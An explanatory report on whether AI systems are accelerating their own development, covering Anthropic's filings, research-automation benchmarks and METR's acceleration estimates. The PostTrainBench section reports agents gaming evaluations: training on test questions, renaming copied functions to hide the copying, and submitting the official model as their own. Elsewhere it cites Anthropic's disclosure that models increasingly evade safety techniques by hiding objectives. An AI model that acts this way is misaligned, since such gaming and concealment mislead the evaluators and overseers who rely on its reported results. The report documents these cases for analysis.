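Anthropic's conduct in June points more clearly to a concern with RSI. It released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made the model less useful for building frontier language models, including work on training software and AI chip design. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic and justified them by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for the same work. Howard argued that if the leading laboratory really wanted to slow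 RSI, it should give up that use and let everyone else have the model.

Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so ordinary commercial motives partly explain the policy. But if Anthropic regarded RSI purely as a slogan, it would have had little reason to risk annoying its customers with a hidden restriction.

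### What Anthropic told investors

In its share prospectus, Anthropic writes that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. It also tells investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

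Mowshowitz goes further and describes "closing the loop", meaning RSI, as Anthropic's core business plan. He interprets the company as expecting to lose to its rivals without it. His paraphrase is stronger than what Anthropic said in its June essay, which presented a closed loop as one of three possible futures.

In a November video for prospective investors, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained how the company looks for "compute multipliers", improvements that let it train an equally good model with less compute. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of compute needs only 25. The gains multiply, so two fourfold multipliers would cut the requirement to about 6 units. Brown said that as Anthropic approaches recursive self-improvement, Claude will find such improvements "entirely by itself", and their number will grow "faster and faster". He gave no date or rate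 for this acceleration.

In June the Miami Herald published a piece arguing that Anthropic's warning about slowing down was real if the language got past the lawyers and bankers and appeared among the risk factors in its prospectus. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that talk of existential risk used to help Anthropic's brand and did it little harm, but that the company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus.

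That liability also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because investors can sue over an omitted risk. Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. A general warning about runaway AI is therefore weak evidence of what managers expect.

Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration is better evidence. Anthropic added the statement in the November amendment and attributed it to internal estimates and expectations for future models. If it had no such estimates, the statement would be hard to defend in court. This suggests that managers expect AI to speed up their research soon, though the speed-up could still fall well short of a fast takeoff.

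On slowing down, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will adopt its other proposed limits only if the whole industry does.

### Is RSI a sales pitch?

Two critics in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubt what the developers say about RSI. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the large developers had all joined a "hype train" about it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's June call for the option of a pause was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to go "full speed ahead". He thinks the growing share of code that AI writes shows that AI is helpful, but does not amount to "a great leap".

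The timing lends this some support. Anthropic published its June essay about a week after filing confidentially to sell shares, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026). In February it had dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the company of using safety to win regulation that would slow its rivals. Anthropic denies this.

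In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom". He points out that the evaluator METR published its report on faster progress at Anthropic two weeks before the shares began trading. Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Most of Salvaggio's case, however, is technical and does not depend on whether anyone is selling shares. He argues that models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, and that this need not carry over to the judgement that research requires.

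Defenders of the companies can reply that hype does not explain why the companies publish unwelcome findings and ask for limits on themselves. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also raised the possibility of a pause, which would cut the future revenue its share price depends on.

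Requests for limits are the weaker part of this reply. Anthropic would pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of that, and if he is right, Anthropic would never have to pause. Unwelcome findings are stronger evidence, although a developer that admits its model is dangerously capable can also be advertising how capable it is.

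Measures that slow a company's work or use its compute are harder to dismiss. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards, The Rundown AI reports. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work. These measures suggest that OpenAI takes the risks of its own models seriously, but they don't show that it expects a fast takeoff, because an unsafe model could damage its business even without one.

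A developer can also believe in RSI and use it to raise money. Anyone who expected RSI would need a great deal of money for chips and would describe RSI to investors as persuasively as possible. We therefore cannot tell a believer from a promoter by the timing of the announcements, and neither motive determines whether AI can do the research.

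## Which parts of AI research can AI systems already do?

AI systems can now do most of the hands-on work of an AI experiment, provided someone has set the goal and chosen how to measure success. The best model has also beaten experts at deciding which experiment to run next, though only on small problems with quick feedback. AI systems are much weaker at choosing which problems are worth solving, and their work often fails close human review.

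The evidence is also uneven, because researchers have mostly tested AI on coding, the work that suits it best. Code is much easier to test than research directions.

### Making a training program faster

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness tests. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

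The test shows a large improvement between models on the same task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run. The human figure also covers only a day's work, so we don't know how far a person would get in a month.

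The gain is smaller when a person stays involved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had AI help, so the experiment compares the two models and doesn't measure the benefit of using AI over working without it.

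### Post-training a small model

Post-training a model is a larger job. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it alone. Each agent got a small pretrained model, one benchmark to improve its score on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The agent had to find its own training data and write its own code. Rank and colleagues repeated this for four models and seven benchmarks, and compared the results with the makers' official post-trained versions of the same models.

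The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%. The pretrained models averaged 7.5% before further training, and the official versions averaged 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain was superficial, because pretrained models can often work out an answer but give it in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues included a few worked examples in the question, the pretrained models' average rose to 18.1%. The agent's result after ten hours of autonomous research was about five percentage points higher than that.

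On narrow targets, the models the agents trained sometimes did better than the official versions. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had the advantage of training for a single benchmark, while Google's staff were building a general assistant. But it had only ten hours of chip time, whereas official post-training takes thousands.

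Agents have improved quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents on one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a weighted average of 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version of Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.0% | 82.2% |
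| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.6% | 49.2% |

The agent beat the official version at calling software functions and came within three percentage points of it on science and health advice. It fell furthest behind at creative writing. The agents that Rank and colleagues studied in March mainly trained the model to imitate example answers. Only those running on Claude tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents used it in a third of their tasks, and Opus 4.6 agents in 3%. Rank and colleagues think that catching up with the official versions will probably require reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models, or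 new methods.

Some agents cheated. An AI auditor raised 12 flags over 84 runs by Opus 4.6, mostly for training on the test questions. In one case the agent renamed copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. An agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead. When Rank and colleagues caught an agent cheating, they scored the run as if no training had happened. A developer that automates post-training would also have to catch cheating, because a model that has memorised the test could score well without being better at other tasks.

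### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of progress on this kind of work. It is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. By early 2026 there were about 230 tasks, according to METR (2026). METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as:

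p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The number β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours would complete 80% of two-hour tasks.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

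Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two years later. By May 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks, and it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human times for long tasks were mostly estimates, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR 2026).

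*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little more than threefold a year from 2019 to 2025, when it doubled about every seven months.

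A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does, and found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range around 2024, so some of the growth in that period looks more impressive than it was. The relationship between task length and difficulty was more regular for longer tasks, so this objection applies less to the recent trend.

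A more serious limitation is that METR's original tasks come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier work and have answers that a program can check. METR compares the people it timed to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the project would often be much faster and would know what the instructions had left out.

Passing an automatic check is also a lower standard than producing something people want to use. SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and counts its fix as correct if the project's tests pass. Maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. Agents might have repaired some of the rejected fixes after hearing the maintainers' objections, as human programmers do. Without that feedback, a model with a near-perfect score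 could still produce usable fixes only about half the time.

### Completing a whole project

AI systems can now reproduce published research fairly easily. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results when given the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later their scores were close to the maximum.

Original research is harder for AI systems. The best example of them attempting it comes from Anthropic, which in April 2026 asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In this research, the weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

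The project's score was the share of the gap a method recovered between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Suppose these were 60% and 80%. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week, which would put the strong model at about 65% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would put it at just over 79%.

The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents worked ten times as many hours, so some of their lead came from the extra time. That may not matter to a laboratory that can buy the extra time for $18,000.

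There are two better reasons for caution. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is much of the difficulty in a new field. The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where Anthropic would want to use it. Human researchers also often find that a method works in a small experiment and fails in a large one, but the failure here means that the 97% figure measures success at the experiment more than progress on the problem.

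Another system, described in *Nature* in March 2026, produced its own research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this "an early proof of concept", which seems right. Workshops are smaller events for early work, and they generally accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference. Their reviewers judge the written paper and rarely rerun the experiments. Acceptance shows that AI can produce a competent small study, but it is little evidence that anyone needed the study.

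### Choosing the next experiment

On most days, research consists of small decisions, such as whether to rerun a test, follow up a strange result or give up on an idea. Anthropic studied such decisions in real sessions between its researchers and Claude from January to March 2026, picking 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better.

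Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%. Because the researchers had gone wrong at all 129 moments, a model could gain an advantage just by suggesting something different. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those comparisons.

The choice of moments matters. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when a researcher is going astray and 20% of the time otherwise. It would then beat the researcher overall only if researchers were going astray at more than two-thirds of their decisions. On these figures, Claude would be more useful as a second opinion for someone who is stuck than as a replacement for the researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% is still good evidence of improvement, because every model faced the same moments.

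*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made a fairer comparison by separating the design of experiments from the programming. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. The first model then chooses what to try next. Each run allows 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks include selecting training data, pretraining language models and protecting models against hostile prompts.

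Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

The main result is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If an expert took 40 hours and a model 20, the ratio would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a ratio of 2.3, with a wide margin of error (1.15 to 4.37) because results varied greatly between tasks. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

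The ratio for the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If one ignores chip time, the final scores show no acceleration and have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result, which matters most to a laboratory that is short of chips, but a laboratory that needs a result nobody has managed before depends more on the slower improvement in final scores.

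None of the models invented a new method. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 of their other experiments, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so this doesn't prove that AI lacks originality. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified one. Forty hours on a single chip may not be enough to invent a new method.

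People were better at telling a real improvement from luck. Two identical training runs can give slightly different scores, so the strongest experts measured that variation first and later ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. Models also depended on having a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison could see the score. Still, most research problems have no reliable score, so this version of the test is probably closer to real research.

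### Choosing the problem

Models have done worse on tests of whether they can pick a problem worth solving, which TasteVal does not measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Almost all the models, including some of the best at other work, scored so close to 50% that they may have been guessing.

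This test treats human opinion as the correct answer, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks where it disagreed with them. Research taste is also not very consistent among humans. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with one another, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only the pairs where people were confident and the scores were far apart.

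Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, judged models' research ideas by comparing them with later publications instead of asking for opinions. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, asked them to propose new work, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions about as well as people did but did far worse than people on concrete approaches. The test favours conventional thinking, because a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a failure.

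METR's November tests are harder to dismiss because one of them asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which METR itself could have used. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test requires knowing what is worth measuring and how a clever model might get around the test. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

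The same gap between designing studies and choosing questions appears outside AI research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions, though many working researchers would also fail to meet that standard.

Training probably explains part of the pattern. As Salvaggio argued, models improve fastest where a program can check the answer, and no program can check whether a research direction is good. Judgement about which problems to work on might therefore keep improving more slowly than other skills. But Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training models directly to design experiments. If that skill has improved this fast as a by-product of other training, training for it directly could speed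 it up. It is less clear how developers would score a model's choice of problems.

### What people still have to do

People still choose the problems and decide what counts as a solution. They also have to check the results, because agents sometimes cheat, mistake luck for progress, or write code that passes its tests but isn't good enough to keep.

People also still do some of the hands-on work, particularly when something goes wrong in an unfamiliar way. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research-debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But AI systems can diagnose other difficult faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two or three days. Research managers have trouble knowing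 in advance which kind of fault they will face.

Laboratories can often get good results from newer models on week-long tasks, but they still need someone who can recognize a bad result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

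## Has AI progress sped up, and how much of that is due to AI?

AI progress has sped up since 2024, though not at every company at once. The first speed-up came when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and AI assistants were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models began improving faster later, towards the end of 2025. METR estimates that they now improve about twice as fast as before, and it guesses that AI's help with research explains most of the difference. Others attribute less of the speed-up to AI. The public cannot tell who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

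### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most complete outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

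METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

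### The capability index

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because models eventually answer nearly everything correctly. The index therefore combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. It does so with item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare candidates who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the method predicts a model's score on a benchmark like this:

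p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one with a capability of 160 would score 73%. Since all the benchmarks share one scale, a model can be placed on it without being tested on every benchmark.

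Easy benchmarks make improvement hard to measure. In the same example, a model that improved from 180 to 190 would raise its score only from 95% to 98%, and a handful of faulty questions could hide the gain. Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly have this problem.

According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

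METR's claim that progress has doubled means that models gain twice as many index points a year as before. An index point is not a natural unit like a metre, so the claim assumes that a point gained by a very strong model represents as much progress as a point gained by a weak one. Whether that is true depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. The benchmarks also consist largely of well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely they track ability in messier work.

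### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
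| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within that analysis. Other reasonable analyses range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so the result depends a good deal on how one draws the trend.

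Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the underlying rate. Scores for the unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. They also raised the estimate to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report on one of its models.

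A jump could still explain part of the rise. After METR published, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper slope afterwards, in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, and this version matched the data quite well. Forecasts depend on how much of the rise was a jump, because a jump happens once, whereas a steeper slope adds to progress every year. If Mythos gained much of its lead from being unusually large, for example, later models would not get the same gain without another increase in size.

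METR's lower figure for the whole industry is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look greater than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the 1.4 would partly reflect that difference.

### Late reasoning or early automation?

One rival explanation starts from an acceleration in 2024 that had nothing to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

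In a further analysis, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted those three best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves fitted any single measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate.

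The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist then looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments, and found that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no acceleration that year but show one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible even in the public data. Each company seems to have doubled its speed once. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration, nostalgebraist argues, the industry might now be moving at four times its original pace. Perhaps Anthropic sped up later simply because it was late to large-scale reasoning training.

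This explanation fits the smaller industry-wide figure. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it works only if Anthropic was late to scale up its training. The public data are also sparse, as nostalgebraist acknowledges.

METR accepts part of the objection, and thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains that METR is claiming that AI is now probably the main reason the faster pace continues, whatever started it. But OpenAI's progress also stayed at its new pace after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be responsible, so a lasting change in speed does not show that AI is the cause. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic's pace kept rising as its models became better researchers, since a single change in training method would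 more naturally produce a single jump to a new, steady pace.

### METR's guess of 80%

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration ("perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's wording), but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

AI apparently achieves this without doing the most important research alone. METR found that AI could not yet contribute to the central parts of model training in ways that were both highly significant and fully autonomous, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the 80%, most of the gain so far comes from AI making human researchers faster.

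Readers cannot check how METR arrived at the figure because Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since a list of what makes training more efficient would help any rival.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts modestly in METR's favour. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models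 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If AI has doubled the pace of capabilities progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works out how much in three steps.

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. Suppose each used to contribute three units of progress a year, six in all. To reach twelve while training compute still contributes three, software must contribute nine, or three times as much as before. With less equal contributions, Cotra gets about 2.5 times, and she widens the range to between two and three because AI may not deserve all the credit.
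2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has diminishing returns. If labour and experiments matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress. That gives a range of four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the faster pace going, AI's contribution has to keep growing, so Cotra guesses that researchers' uplift is now about ten times.

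A tenfold uplift here means that a researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading, coding and everything else in one day. This is better than having a team of ten, because teams waste effort on coordination. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, close to her estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of their own speed and the calculation assumes that research compute stayed on its earlier trend.

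### Did more research compute do part of the work?

Tadepalli (2026) challenges that last assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the compute that researchers use for experiments is a separate resource, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand it. When AI lets researchers write and set up many more experiments, they need more chips to run them.

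Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. Each input has diminishing returns, so doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, because the exponents add up to 1. The table gives other cases, with every figure relative to the old trend.

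| Labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2.1 times |
| Unchanged | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 3.5 times | Unchanged | 2.0 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 4.0 times |

The same doubling of progress could therefore come from AI that makes researchers 3.5 times as productive, or from AI that doubles their productivity while the company doubles its experiments. Someone who overlooks the extra compute would greatly overestimate how much the AI helps researchers.

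If a company always expands research compute in step with AI's uplift, the formula gives 55% of the credit to AI and 45% to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, explains that Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% METR credited to AI, which reduces AI's share to 44% and gives compute 36%. The remaining 20% goes to other causes, as in METR's estimate.

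Some of METR's own interviews support the idea. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see which work. Another said they were short of ideas and compute but no longer short of code. METR also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can simply add more.

But the argument depends on what Anthropic would rationally do, and Tadepalli gives no figures for what it did. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that labour growth has accelerated but compute growth has not. He doesn't give separate figures for research compute either. They can't both be right about Anthropic's experiments, and the company could resolve the disagreement by publishing its quarterly research compute use.

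The weakest part of Tadepalli's case is his assumption that each additional unit of compute costs the same. He admits that this is probably false, because Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. If the cost per unit rises, a sensible company would add less compute. By his calculation, AI would deserve 80% of the credit only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic paid well above its usual rates for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, so its costs were rising, but nothing public suggests that they rose that steeply.

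Anthropic might also have been slow to move chips into research. AI's share would reach 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that implausible because leading laboratories argue constantly over who gets compute. He also does not think labour matters enough to support METR's figure. Labour would need about 90% of the weight in the formula, but Epoch AI estimates that developers spend less on staff than on research compute.

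He suggests, more charitably, that METR may have counted the extra experiments as part of AI's contribution because they only became worthwhile once AI could run them. That seems fair for estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. It is less helpful for predicting what happens when the company can't get more chips, because researchers would then have to rely on the contribution from labour alone.

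### Code, surveys and autonomous work

Anthropic's internal figures all suggest faster work, but none measures the speed of research. For example, Claude's share of newly merged code rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, but this doesn't measure how much sooner the company finished its projects. An engineer who used to type 100 lines a day and now reviews 100 lines written by Claude may be no more productive.

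Output per engineer is more informative. Anthropic reports that it was flat from 2021 to 2024, but that by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

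Some of the code would also never have existed without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years' salary.

In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that how much research speeds up when researchers produce eight times as much code depends on how important code is compared with everything else they do. In the simplest model, the increase in code is raised to a power that represents code's importance. If that power is one-third, eight times the code doubles the value of a researcher's work, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa thinks the true multiplier is plausibly above 2, although he allows that staff may write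 code of little research value because doing so with AI is fun.

Asking researchers directly avoids the problem of counting lines. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects of the kind they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the 800 fixes. Anthropic considers the estimate plausible but expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower.

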